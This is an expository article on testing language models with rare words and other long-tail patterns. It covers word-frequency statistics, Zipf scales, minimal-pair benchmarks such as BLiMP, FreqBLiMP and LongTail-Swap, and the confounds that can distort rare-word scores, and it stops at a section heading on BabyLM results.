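# Testing language models on rare words and other rare patterns

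## Word frequency, the long tail and what an average score measures

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting it to better predict each piece of that writing from what came before. Researchers compare models by their scores on shared tests, which are nearly always averages over many items. Tests on rare material focus on items that have little effect on most of those averages: words that occur at most once in a million words, unusual sentence patterns, obscure facts, and uncommon versions of tasks that models usually do well.

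Rare words make up most of a language's vocabulary if each distinct word is counted once, but a reader seldom meets any particular one.

### Zipf's law in a million words

A type is a distinct word, and an occurrence is one appearance of it in a text, so "the dog saw the cat" has four types and five occurrences. The Brown corpus is a collection of 500 samples of American prose published in 1961. Baroni (2006), in *Distributions in text*, counted 53,076 types and 996,883 occurrences in it.

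Ten of those types (the, of, and, to, a, in, that, is, was, for) account for about 23% of the occurrences. About 135 types, roughly 0.25% of the vocabulary, make up half of the text. Linguists call a word that occurs exactly once a hapax, and the 24,374 hapaxes make up 46% of the Brown vocabulary. Types that occur at most three times make up 68% of the vocabulary but only 5% of the text. Types occur 19 times on average, but the median is two.

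Many of the rare types are ordinary words. In the Brown corpus, "parentheses" occurs once, and "arson" and "blitz" each occur twice. "Salaries" with a capital S also occurs only once, because capitalized and lower-case forms are counted as separate types.

George Kingsley Zipf, a philologist, studied this lopsided shape systematically in the first half of the twentieth century. Zipf's law relates the frequency f of a word to its rank r in a list that runs from the most common word to the least common:

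f = C / r^a

C and a are constants fitted to the text, and a is usually close to 1. If a is exactly 1, C is the count of the most common word, the second most common should occur half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The Brown counts roughly follow this pattern.

| Rank | Word | Actual count | Count predicted by 62,642 / rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 62,642 | 62,642 |
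| 2 | of | 35,971 | 31,321 |
| 3 | and | 27,831 | 20,881 |
| 10 | for | 8,811 | 6,264 |
| 8,000 | (one of many ties) | 10 | 7.8 |
| 20,000 | (one of many ties) | 3 | 3.1 |
| 50,000 | (one of many ties) | 1 | 1.3 |

The prediction is too low by a quarter or more for some of the common words and close for the rare ones. It describes a general shape, and texts depart from it in detail. The few very common items are called the head of the distribution, and the many rare ones are called its tail, or long tail.

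A larger sample contains more examples of each rare word, but it also brings in new rare words. A word that occurs once in a million words should occur about a hundred times in a hundred million. Yet in the written part of the British National Corpus, which has 86 million word occurrences, Baroni found that 46% of distinct word forms occurred only once. Grouping inflected forms such as "go" and "went" under one dictionary form, or lemma, leaves fewer rare items but much the same curve. The proportion is higher for longer units, with 92% of the distinct three-word sequences in the Brown corpus occurring only once. Rare combinations therefore appear constantly in a model's input, even when the text is made entirely of common words.

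### Measuring how rare a word is

Raw counts depend on the size of the corpus, so researchers convert them to rates. The simplest rate is occurrences per million words, or parts per million. On the Zipf scale, a word's value is the base-10 logarithm of its occurrences per billion words, which is 3 more than the logarithm of its parts per million. A word that occurs once per million words has a Zipf value of 3, one that occurs ten times per million has 4, and one that occurs once per hundred million has 1. "The" occurs about 62,800 times per million words in the Brown corpus, so its Zipf value is about 7.8.

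Psychologists who study word recognition introduced the scale in 2014, along with a set of word counts from British television subtitles. The documentation of *The Children and Young People's Books Lexicon (CYP-LEX)*, a database of words in British children's books, recommends it over the plain logarithm of parts per million, partly because it avoids the negative values that the older measure gives to words rarer than one per million.

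No agreed cutoff separates rare words from common ones. The University of Nottingham, which hosts a search page for the subtitle counts, labels Zipf values of 1 to 3 as low frequency and 4 to 7 as high. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025), a test of rare words for small models, places the long tail below ten occurrences per million words, or Zipf 4. By that standard, the tail contains 84% of the distinct words in the Brown corpus but only 10% of its occurrences. The rarest group in *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026), a grammar test at several levels of word frequency, runs from Zipf 1.2 to 2.2, or one occurrence in about 6 to 63 million words. A word just below the *LongTail-Swap* cutoff is about sixty times as common as the most common word in that group, so two studies of "rare words" can have almost no words in common.

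A small corpus also gives unreliable frequency estimates for rare words. A word that appears once in the million-word Brown corpus has an estimated rate of one per million, but its true rate may be a tenth of that. A word that rare has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a million words, and there are so many such words that some will appear. Estimating the frequency of very rare words takes counts from hundreds of millions of words or more.

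### How a model assigns probability to a sentence

Language models do not process text word by word. They process tokens, which are pieces of text that are often smaller than a word; a common word is usually one token, and a rare word may be three or four. (Corpus linguists use "token" for an occurrence of a whole word, which is a different thing.) At each position the model produces a probability for every token it could place there, given all the tokens so far. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its actual tokens. Because such products become tiny, researchers add logarithms instead:

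log P(sentence) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ given x₁) + log p(x₃ given x₁, x₂) + …

This sum is the sentence's log probability. It is always negative, and a value closer to zero means that the model assigns the sentence a higher probability. For models that fill gaps instead of predicting the next token, Algayres and colleagues hid each token in turn, took its log probability given the rest of the sentence, and added up the results.

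Average loss is the negative log probability of a text divided by its number of tokens. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and, for a rare word at the end, 0.01. The product is 0.0001, and its natural logarithm is −9.21. The average loss is therefore 2.30 and the perplexity is 10, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if there were ten equally likely tokens at every step.

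The rare word makes up a quarter of the tokens but contributes 4.61 of the total loss of 9.21, or half. Average loss is therefore more sensitive to rare words than a plain count of right and wrong answers would be. But it still weights each word type by how often it occurs in running text, and developers train models by lowering this same average. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), explains that the expected adjustment a model receives from a given fact is proportional to that fact's frequency in the training text. Rare material is therefore hard to learn, and the same weighting gives it very little effect on the score.

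### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

A sentence about an oryx should be less probable than one about a dog, so a low log probability is not a sign of error. To test a model's knowledge of grammar, researchers compare two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not, called a minimal pair. White and Arase give the example of "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". The model passes if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher log probability. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it passes, which would be 50% by guessing.

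The method is useful because the two sentences in each pair share most of their vocabulary, so rare words lower the probability of both. When White and Arase swapped in rarer words, the log probability of the acceptable sentences fell steadily, but accuracy on the pairs fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

The cancellation is imperfect when the two sentences contain different content words. One of White and Arase's pairs consists of "All fitters are lauded by most laymen" and the same sentence with "toiled" instead of "lauded". A model could choose correctly because "toil" takes no object and so has no passive, or because "lauded" was more likely in that position for some other reason.

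The standard collection of English minimal pairs is BLiMP, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 sentence patterns, including subject–verb agreement, reflexive pronouns and limits on how English forms questions. A program generated the sentences by filling templates from a list of mostly common words. The median content word in BLiMP has a Zipf value of 4.26, or about 18 occurrences per million. Algayres and colleagues sorted the pairs by how often their critical words occur in the 100-million-word training text of BabyLM, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. When the two sentences had different critical words, they used the rarer one. Even so, about two-thirds of the pairs were in the most common group, with 512 occurrences or more. Only 414 of nearly 67,000 pairs had a critical word that occurred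 at most once in the text.

A high BLiMP score is thus good evidence about grammar in common vocabulary, but it provides very little information about the tail. The 414 pairs are spread unevenly over the patterns and are too few to learn much from.

### One pair of models, two averages

Suppose two models both score 95% on common words, but on rare words model A scores 80% and model B scores 60%. Suppose also that rare words make up 5% of occurrences and 80% of types, proportions not far from those of the Brown corpus.

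| | Common words | Rare words | Average over occurrences | Average over types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 94.25% | 83% |
| Model B | 95% | 60% | 93.25% | 67% |

The average over occurrences weights the score on common words by 0.95 and the score on rare words by 0.05, so model A gets 90.25 + 4 = 94.25. The average over types counts each distinct word once, so the weights are 0.20 and 0.80, and model A gets 19 + 64 = 83. Since the models tie on common words, the gap between their averages is the 20-point gap on rare words multiplied by the weight of those words. That gap is 1 point when averaging over occurrences and 16 points when averaging over types.

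The average over occurrences gives the chance that a model will handle a word picked at random from a page. It suits a keyboard that suggests the next word, where a mistake on "the" is as bad as a mistake on "oryx" and "the" comes up far more often. The average over types gives the chance for a word picked at random from the vocabulary list, which is what a dictionary publisher needs to know before using a model to draft an entry for every headword.

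Neither average suits every purpose. The average over types depends heavily on the word list, which in a real corpus is full of names, misspellings and accidents like the capitalized "Salaries". Counting more text adds rare words to the list and lowers the score, even if the model hasn't changed. The average over occurrences gives every error the same weight, although the rare word is often the one that the sentence is about. Badhe and colleagues cite medical imaging, where a system with high overall accuracy can consistently miss a rare but aggressive form of cancer. They want evaluators to report results separately by frequency. There is a strong case for this, because readers can weight separate scores to suit the job but can't recover them from the average.

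Sampling error is another reason to split them. With 1,000 test words drawn at random from running text, the 1-point gap between A and B has a standard error of about 1.1 points, assuming the two scores are independent, so the test could easily put the models in the wrong order. With 1,000 words drawn from the tail, the gap is 20 points, with a standard error of 2.

Published test scores often correspond to neither average. A BLiMP score counts every pair equally, so the weight of rare words depends on how often the word list and templates happened to put them in the pairs.

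### The claim, and two other ways to read a gap

Models A and B are hypothetical, so we still need to test whether real models that look alike on common material differ more on rare material. Algayres and colleagues measure this with a spread ratio, the gap between the best and worst model on the rarest words divided by the same gap on the most common words. Their results are mixed. The ratio for word meaning was 3.8 among small models trained on 100 million words. For grammatical agreement, it was 0.90 among models trained on 10 million words, meaning the gap was slightly narrower on rare words than on common ones.

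If the gap does widen, it may reflect memory rather than ability, depending on the items. A model can't work out from general principles that a "cusk" is a fish, so one that fails on the word may simply have had too little text about fish. But to reject "these book" with a rare noun in place of "book", a model needs only the regular plural ending, which it could learn from thousands of other nouns. Rejecting "toiled by most laymen" requires a fact about one particular verb, that "toil" has no passive. If models differ mainly on items like "cusk" and "toil", scores on rare items largely measure what each model has stored, which matters a good deal to users but is a poor guide to how well the model generalizes.

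The other reply, that the average already ranks models well enough, holds only when both averages put the models in the same order. They do for models A and B: A scores higher on both, so a buyer who wanted only the better model could have used either. Real scores offer some support for the reply, since Algayres and colleagues found that models with higher BLiMP scores also tended to do better on the team's own rare-word test. But suppose a model C scores 97% on common words and 60% on rare ones. Its average over occurrences is 95.15%, which is higher than model A's, while its average over types is 67.4%, more than 15 points below A's. The buyer's choice between A and C would therefore depend on which average they used. If the order had stayed the same, a wider gap would have helped the buyer judge how much the choice mattered, but it wouldn't have changed which model to choose.

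## Choosing rare words and building test sentences

A test of rare words starts with a list of word frequencies. Researchers can count words in the model's training text or take a general estimate of how often people use each word. "Rare" means something quite different depending on which source they choose.

### Where the counts come from

Algayres and colleagues could count exactly how often each word occurs in a model's training text, because BabyLM gives its entrants the same text. It comes in versions of 10 million and 100 million words and mixes Wikipedia articles, children's stories, film subtitles, recorded conversations and speech to children. If "oryx" occurs once in that text, a model trained on it has one sentence from which to learn the word. The test suits only models trained on that text, so the team published the program that builds the test to let anyone with another English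 corpus make a new version.

Most developers of large models keep their training text private, so researchers can't count exactly how often a word appears in it. White and Arase instead used Robyn Speer's *wordfreq*, a free software library that estimates word frequencies in over 40 languages. For English it draws on seven kinds of text: Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. For each word, the library discards the highest and lowest of the seven frequencies and averages the rest. This prevents one unusual source from making a word look common, but it also lowers the estimate for a word that people use almost entirely on one site.

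The library has three limits that matter for rare words. First, its English list stops at one occurrence per 100 million words, or Zipf 1, and gives every rarer word a value of 0. The rarest *FreqBLiMP* group begins just above that cutoff, at 1.2. Second, the library estimates a phrase's frequency from the frequencies of its parts, and the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, it gives "owl-flavored" a Zipf value of 3.3, or about two occurrences per million words. White and Arase excluded hyphenated nouns from their new vocabulary. Third, the data stop at about 2021. Speer has ended updates because of generative AI's effect on the data, as Research Live reported in *Language research project ceases as generative AI has 'polluted the data'*, so the list will become less accurate for recent vocabulary.

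An outside estimate gives a word's rate of occurrence, but a model's exposure to the word also depends on the size of its training text. A word at Zipf 1.2 occurs about 16 times per billion words. If a large model's training text has a trillion words and resembles Speer's sources, it contains that word about 16,000 times. A word that occurs once in the larger BabyLM text has nearly the same rate, Zipf 1, but a model trained on that text has only a single sentence to learn it from. Both words count as rare, but testing the BabyLM model shows what a model learns from almost nothing, while testing the large model shows how it handles words that are scarce relative to the rest of its training text.

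White and Arase found that all seven of their base models (those trained only to predict text) assigned steadily lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, as estimated by *wordfreq*. The rank correlations were 0.979 or higher, where 1 means that two orderings agree exactly. This supports *wordfreq* as a guide to large groups of words, though a particular word could still be much more common in one model's training text than in another's.

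### Forms, lemmas and bins

Suppose "donkeys" occurs three times in a model's training text and "donkey" 200 times. The form "donkeys" is rare, but the model has had plenty of chances to learn what a donkey is. Counting lemmas, which groups all forms of a word together, avoids this problem but can hide rare forms. A model may handle a common verb well in the past tense and poorly in a form it has hardly seen.

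*LongTail-Swap* counts surface forms, then applies a rule to remove rare words whose other forms are more common. A program adds regular endings ("-s", "-ed", "-ing") to each word, keeps the results that are in an English dictionary, and adds up the counts of all the forms. If the total exceeds the upper limit of the word's frequency bin, the program drops the word. The rule misses irregular forms. The team's sample of verbs that occur two or three times includes "redid" and "misspoke", and adding regular endings to these doesn't produce "redo" or "misspeak".

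The same word lists contain errors in the automatic labels. The team tagged each word's part of speech with a standard program and kept only nouns and verbs, since other classes have too few rare members. Its sample of verbs that occur once includes "heliolatry", "lengthwise" and "clayey", and the sample from the next bin includes "meathead" and "almshouses". The verb samples from bins with 16 or more occurrences contain no such obvious mistakes, although the adjective "creepy" is among the sampled nouns that occur 32 to 63 times. Some of the mislabeled words may drop out at a later stage, but for verbs at least, tagging errors seem to be concentrated among the rare words that the test is meant to measure.

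*FreqBLiMP* also measures frequency by surface form, so "walks", "walked" and "walking" each need a suitable Zipf value. This ensures that the exact form in the test sentence is rare. But White and Arase describe no equivalent of the donkey rule, so a rare form of a familiar word can still count as a rare word.

Bins need to widen as frequency increases, because most types would land in the lowest bin if all the bins were equally wide. Algayres and colleagues used powers of two, from 1 to 512, with an extra bin for inflected forms that never occur in the training text. They also sorted BLiMP's pairs into these bins and found very different coverage.

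| Occurrences in the 100-million-word text | Approximate Zipf value | BLiMP pairs | *LongTail-Swap* items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 129 | 2,649 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 285 | 4,454 |
| 2–3 | 1.3–1.5 | 157 | 4,712 |
| 4–7 | 1.6–1.8 | 348 | 4,726 |
| 8–15 | 1.9–2.2 | 793 | 4,274 |
| 16–31 | 2.2–2.5 | 1,916 | 4,224 |
| 32–63 | 2.5–2.8 | 3,088 | 4,149 |
| 64–127 | 2.8–3.1 | 4,031 | 4,119 |
| 128–255 | 3.1–3.4 | 5,087 | 4,574 |
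| 256–511 | 3.4–3.7 | 6,399 | 4,977 |
| 512 or more | 3.7 and up | 44,760 | 8,218 |

Comparing BLiMP's rare and common bins also means comparing different mixes of grammar. All 2,000 pairs on reflexive agreement and all 4,000 on quantifiers are in the top frequency bin, while nearly half of the 414 pairs in the two lowest bins test either limits on question formation or words such as "any" that need a negative context. When the team compared the bins anyway, the rank correlation between accuracy and frequency was 0.89 with counts from the 10-million-word text but only 0.29 with counts from the larger one.

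In the 100-million-word version of *LongTail-Swap*, the top bin starts at about 5 occurrences per million words, half the paper's own cutoff for the long tail. Some of the bin's "common" words are therefore long-tail words by that definition. In the 10-million-word version, it starts at 51 per million, so the drop in accuracy from the top bin to the bottom covers a different range of word frequencies in each version.

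White and Arase used three word-frequency ranges with gaps between them: Zipf 3.5 to 5.5, 2.4 to 3.2, and 1.2 to 2.2. They chose the limits by trial and error so that the ranges were clearly separate but still held enough suitable words. The gaps keep small errors in the frequency estimates from moving a word into the neighboring range.

### Building a *LongTail-Swap* item

After choosing the words, Algayres and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, write a sentence for each one. A program then paired the sentences and swapped their target words, turning two acceptable sentences into two unacceptable ones. The three tasks differ in why the new sentences are unacceptable.

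| Task | Acceptable sentences | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| WordSwap (meaning) | The cat is sleeping on the mat. / The boat is sailing on the sea. | The boat is sleeping on the mat. / The cat is sailing on the sea. |
| InflectionSwap (word form) | He couldn't sleep last night. / The baby was sleeping peacefully. | He couldn't sleeping last night. / The baby was sleep peacefully. |
| AgreementSwap (agreement) | The strategist analyzes. / The strategists analyze. | The strategists analyzes. / The strategist analyze. |

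WordSwap requires the two words to have the same part of speech and come from the same bin. "Cat" and "boat" stand in for pairs like "captivation" and "spectrography". The program also discards any sentence containing a word that never occurs in the training text, because such a word could affect the model's performance on the words being tested.

InflectionSwap exchanges two forms of one word. Too few pairs have both forms in the same bin, so each pair goes into the bin of its rarer form. Only this task and AgreementSwap have items in the zero bin, because the other tasks depend on a word's meaning, which a model cannot learn if the word never appears in its training data. The overall score for that bin therefore leaves out WordSwap, the task on which rare words cause the most trouble, so it is misleadingly high compared with the score for words that occur once.

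AgreementSwap tests whether verbs agree with their subjects, reflexive pronouns with their antecedents, and determiners with their nouns. For the first two, Llama wrote both a short version and a long one with a clause between the agreeing words, as in "The strategist that can be trusted, analyzes". The program usually cuts the sentence off after the agreeing word. Otherwise, in a sentence such as "This misconduct is a serious offense", the words "is" and "a" would also show that the subject is singular, and the item would test more than "this" against "these". The fragments are hardly natural English, but the wrong one should still be less probable than the right one.

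### The "blick" filter

A word that occurs only once in the training data may occur in a sentence that reveals almost nothing about it. For example, "She wrote down the word cusk" doesn't indicate whether a cusk is a fish or a hat. A model that saw "cusk" only in that sentence couldn't be expected to put the word in the right context, so a test item for it would measure luck.

To test for this, the WordSwap filter replaces the target word in a training sentence with the invented word "blick" and gives the sentence to Llama as an example of usage. Llama then has to choose which of the two new sentences uses "blick" correctly. If the training sentence described a blick sleeping on the windowsill, for example, the better guess would be the sentence that puts a blick on a mat, not the one that puts it at sea. Llama was trained on far more text than the small models and has probably already learned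 what "cusk" means, so the swap keeps it from relying on that knowledge.

Llama answered the question twice, with the choices in opposite orders, and then twice more for the other word in the pair. The item was kept only if all four answers were right. This filter is fairly strict, because random guessing would pass an item only one time in 16 and always picking the first option would never pass one.

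The filter also changes what the test measures. It keeps only words with an informative training sentence, so the rare words in WordSwap are easier to learn than rare words in general. The bias varies by bin. The filter uses one sentence per word, which is all the evidence for a word that occurs once. For a word with 300 occurrences, it leaves out the other 299 and may reject an item that the full set would make easy. Llama can also draw on its knowledge of cats, windowsills and the sea, so a model with little knowledge of the world may fail an item that Llama can solve from one sentence.

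For the two grammar tasks, the team assumed that one occurrence is enough to show how a word behaves, and simply had Llama choose the correct sentence from each pair, again showing each pair in both orders. For agreement, a program also checked that the sentences followed the intended rule.

### Why the test scores four sentences

A model may favor one word over another for reasons unrelated to the sentence, such as the word being slightly more common or consisting of fewer tokens. In a two-sentence test, this preference can look like knowledge.

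A hypothetical model could have learned nothing about "oryx" or "cusk" and still always give a sentence with "oryx" a log probability 4 points higher than the same sentence with "cusk".

| Context | With "oryx" | With "cusk" | Higher | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ___ grazed on the plain. | −30 | −34 | oryx | yes |
| The ___ swam along the seabed. | −29 | −33 | oryx | no |

A test with only the grazing sentence would mark the model correct, and one with only the swimming sentence would mark it wrong. With both sentences, the model gets one out of two, the same as guessing would get on average. If a sentence's log probability is roughly a general bias toward its word plus a measure of how well the word fits the context, the bias helps in one comparison exactly as much as it hurts in the other.

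The design removes undeserved credit, but it can also hide weak knowledge. If the model had some idea that an oryx grazes, worth 1 point in each context, the 4-point bias would still decide both comparisons and the score would stay at 50%. A score near chance can therefore mean that a model knows nothing about the words or that it strongly prefers one of them.

Algayres and colleagues tested how much the extra sentences matter by scoring the items with and without them. They used half as many four-sentence items, which kept the number of comparisons equal, and calculated the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy.

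| Training text | Task | Two sentences | Four sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | WordSwap | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | InflectionSwap | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| | AgreementSwap | −0.18 | 0.88 |
| 100 million words | WordSwap | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | InflectionSwap | −0.34 | 0.92 |
| | AgreementSwap | −0.45 | 0.51 |

With two sentences instead of four, the link to frequency disappears from the grammar tasks or even reverses. WordSwap hardly changes, probably because its two words always come from the same bin, so biases toward one or the other have no consistent direction. In the grammar tasks, one form is often much more common than the other, and a model can pass half the comparisons just by assigning more probability to the common form. The evidence remains weak for AgreementSwap on the larger text, where even the four-sentence correlation of 0.51 isn't statistically significant.

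### Rebuilding BLiMP with rarer words

*LongTail-Swap* tests word forms and three kinds of agreement. White and Arase wanted to keep all 67 of BLiMP's sentence patterns and change only how common the words are. Their September 2026 version of *FreqBLiMP* generates new sentences from BLiMP's templates, with 1,000 pairs for each pattern in each of the three Zipf windows, or 201,000 pairs in all. It controls the frequency of nouns, verbs and adjectives, which make up a little over three words in a sentence of about eight. Names and grammatical words stay as they were.

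BLiMP's word list was far too small for this. The researchers added words from Open English WordNet, a free dictionary database, and labeled each with the properties that the templates need, such as whether a noun is animate or countable and whether a verb takes an object. They rejected nouns whose senses fall into incompatible classes. The rarest group uses 15,111 lemmas, compared with 2,607 in BLiMP. Its 20 most frequent lemmas make up 4% of the controlled words, down from 14.3% in BLiMP, so trouble with a few words can't have much effect on a model's total score.

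For some patterns, a dictionary label isn't enough to choose suitable words. One pair in the rarest group contrasts "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" with the same sentence using "lolled". This is a valid test only if "lug" allows a passive and "loll" doesn't. The researchers therefore listed verbs and adjectives by hand for passives, omitted objects and several other patterns.

English doesn't always have enough rare words to fill such lists. "There" can be the subject of "There seems to be a problem" but not of "There tries to be a problem", and few verbs behave like "seem". When a list had fewer than ten words in the required window, the program added the nearest ones outside it. The critical words in the passive patterns are all within their windows. In the pattern that contrasts verbs like "seem" and "try", none of the critical verbs in the rarest group's acceptable sentences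 are as rare as intended, but 74% of those in its unacceptable sentences are. White and Arase mark the affected patterns as descriptive, which is right because the test varies more than rarity in those patterns.

An earlier version shows why they regenerated the sentences. In *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation* (March 2026), White and Arase swapped new words into BLiMP's finished sentences, turning "Irene hired that man" into "Irene revitalized that procurator". The program replaced verbs, then nouns, then adjectives in both sentences of each pair, and dropped the few items for which it found no suitable word. It left irregular verbs unchanged for lack of rare replacements. It also chose words by the frequency of the lemma, so some inflected forms fell outside the intended frequency range.

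Swapping words lowered accuracy more than rarity did. Even when the new words were common, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points from the original BLiMP, depending on the model. Going from common words to the rarest ones lowered it by only another 0.4 to 2.2 points. Comparing the original sentences with the rare-word ones would therefore overstate the effect of frequency, since most of the loss came from swapping. Regeneration reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.2 points from swapping in the March study and 3.9 from regeneration in the September study, so it is safer to compare groups of sentences built by the same procedure.

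How the test sentences are built can even change whether rarer words help or hurt. With rarer words, models did 3.6 points worse on agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") in the March study, but 0.7 points better in the September study. On a group of patterns that includes the "seem" verbs, they did 2.8 points better in March and 3.3 points worse in September. The two studies used mostly different models, which may explain part of these reversals, but differences of a few points in a single area of grammar still deserve caution.

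### Letting a model decide what is rare

Word counts can't identify a sentence that is unusual but made of common words. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, instead used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to assign a log probability to each example in existing datasets. They put the least probable examples in the test set and the rest in the training set. They then trained other models on this training set and compared the results with those from a random split.

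| Dataset and task | Model | Random division | Likelihood Split | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (turning questions into database queries) | T5-base | 78.6% | 66.0% | 59% |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | ELECTRA-large | 91.0% | 82.6% | 93% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | RoBERTa-large | 84.4% | 79.3% | 33% |

The last column is relative. On SNLI, errors rose from 9.0% to 17.4%, which nearly doubles them although accuracy fell by only 8.4 points.

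Long sentences have low probabilities because they contain more tokens, so Godbole and Jia also made a version that picks the least probable examples within each length. The SNLI test became slightly harder. The Spider test became easier, but scores were still 7.3 points lower than with the random division. The method finds rare vocabulary, since the Spider test sets had a larger share of words that occur at most once per million words in American subtitles. But the method also finds complicated syntax, difficult database queries and spelling mistakes, and the score doesn't distinguish these from rare vocabulary.

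Using a language model to choose a test for language models is circular. The test could be unfair to the model that chose it, but GPT-2 suffered no special penalty on Spider, where it trailed T5 by 9.3 points with a random division and by 8.8 points with the Likelihood Split. The test could also favor examples that similar models all find hard. The medium and large versions of GPT-2 ranked the examples almost identically, and other models trained on similar text probably would too, so rarity may be only one of the reasons an example is selected.

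To check that rarity was the cause, Godbole and Jia reversed the division, training on improbable examples and testing on probable ones. ELECTRA-large reached 96.7% on SNLI, well above its score on the random division. They concluded that models struggle specifically to generalize to the tail. But the result would be similar if the probable examples were just easier, and human accuracy suggests they are. People scored 88.7% on random SNLI test sets and 83.6% on the Likelihood Split. Rare wording shouldn't trouble people much in short descriptions of photographs, so part of the models' drop in accuracy probably comes from ambiguous or mislabeled examples.

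The circularity would be worse for minimal pairs, because their score compares probabilities. Choosing sentences because the model gives them low probability, and then reporting that low probability, would show nothing. Counts are a cruder measure of rarity, but they don't depend on the model.

### Faults that look like an effect of rarity

Unsolvable items are the most basic fault. Every model scores near 50% on them, including models that do well on other rare words. They also shrink the measured gap between models. If two models differ by 20 points on solvable items and 30% of the items are unsolvable, the measured gap is only 14 points, since both models guess on the unsolvable ones. If more of the items for rare words are unsolvable than those for common words, a test of whether models differ more on rare words will underestimate the difference.

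Human judges can help find such items, but their failures need interpretation. One *FreqBLiMP* pair contrasts "Every opa isn't slicing himself" with the same sentence ending in "itself". White and Arase's annotators didn't know that an opa is a grandfather, though a model may have learned the word. In another pair, "Those zoologists congeal" is supposed to be better than "Those zoologists assail" because "congeal" needs no object, but it is so odd that a reader may reject both. Native speakers answered "can't decide" more often as the words in such patterns became rarer.

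Giveaway cues have the opposite effect on scores. They let a model pass without the knowledge that the item is meant to test, so accuracy stays high where it should fall. Researchers can detect a cue by splitting the items by whether it favors the right or the wrong answer. *FreqBLiMP* happens to contain such a split. Two of its patterns contrast adjectives like "tedious" with a small group like "likely" and "supposed". The acceptable sentence has the "tedious" type in one pattern and the "likely" type in the other. In the middle window, the program could find rare words of the "tedious" type but mostly had to use more common ones for the small group. Compared with the common-word window, accuracy fell by 19.5 points where the acceptable sentence had the rarer adjective and rose by 12.9 points where it had the more common one. This would be expected if the models were partly choosing the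 more familiar adjective.

Sentence length is another possible cue. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a collection of minimal pairs for words such as "any", makes unacceptable sentences by either deleting or replacing the word that permits "any". Deletion shortens the sentence, which could raise its probability. *BLiMPPI* compared the two methods in seven languages and concluded that the difference in length does not distort results for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Length mattered more for simple models based on counts of word sequences.

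Implausible sentences are harder to avoid, because a program that picks rare words at random will seldom pick words that belong together. White and Arase looked up pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The share of pairs that never occurred in the corpus was 9.3% for the original BLiMP, 17.7% for the common-word group of *FreqBLiMP*, and 86.3% for its rarest group. Because sentences with rarer words also tend to be odder, a fall in accuracy could come from either the rarity or the oddness.

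Oddness does less harm when both sentences in a pair would mean the same thing. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that if two sentences express one message, their probabilities can reveal which is grammatical no matter how unlikely the message is. For example, "Irene revitalized that procurator" and "Irene revitalized those procurator" are about equally strange. Pairs with different verbs lack this protection, and WordSwap measures implausibility itself, such as that of a sleeping boat. White and Arase measured the effect of plausibility by comparing sentences of the same pattern and frequency group whose word combinations were more or less familiar. Average accuracy ranged from 75.8% for the least familiar quarter to 78.0% for the most familiar. Plausibility therefore affects accuracy, but the effect is small compared with the drops of 10 points or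 more that they found in some individual patterns.

Rare words also break into more tokens. Acceptable sentences in *FreqBLiMP* average 9.7 tokens in the common group and 14.0 in the rarest, though the two groups' sentences have almost the same number of words. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found, mostly in small English models, that a string gets significantly more probability as a single token than when it is split. If one critical word in a pair is a single token and the other is three, a model may assign the first a higher probability for that reason alone.

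Splitting words into pieces can also help a model on grammar tests. Algayres and colleagues suggest that when a plural noun is split into a stem and a separate "s", a model can get the agreement right without recognizing the noun. Splitting could therefore raise or lower accuracy, and the overall average won't be enough to tell which.

White and Arase checked for an effect of length by matching common and rare items with nearly equal token counts. This kept about a third of the pairs, and the average loss of accuracy grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points, so longer token sequences don't explain the decline. But they matched items on the average length of the two sentences in a pair, so the acceptable sentence could still be longer or shorter than the unacceptable one. In the March version they compared the lengths of the two sentences and found only a small difference on average, but large differences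 in opposite directions could cancel out. A more direct check would be to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the acceptable sentence has more tokens and pairs in which it has fewer.

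## Small models trained on known text, and whether they differ more on rare words

Algayres and colleagues ran *LongTail-Swap* on models from the BabyLM competition, for which exact word counts are available.

### The BabyLM setting

BabyLM is a competition, begun in 2023, in which entrants may train models on up to 10 million words in the Strict-Small track and up to 100 million in the Strict track. A twelve-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words, whereas developers train large models on trillions. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the competition is meant to serve both engineers, who want methods that learn more from less text, and scientists, who want models whose input is close enough to a person's that experiments on them might apply to people. But according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of each of the first two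 training texts was developmentally plausible, meaning the kind of language a child could hear or read.

Exact counts require the official texts, which BabyLM publishes. Entrants may use their own text within the word limit, but Algayres and colleagues left those models out. The 2026 English texts have had toxic material removed, so anyone who wants exact counts for this year's entrants would need to rebuild the test items. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) also announced training in languages other than English. WordSwap could work in other languages unchanged, but the two grammar tasks rely on rules for English word endings.

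A model may train up to ten times on the one sentence that contains a hapax, a word that appears only once in the text. Developers usually run a model through the text several times, and the rules now allow ten passes with no limit on computing, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains.

### Large losses on meaning, smaller ones on grammar

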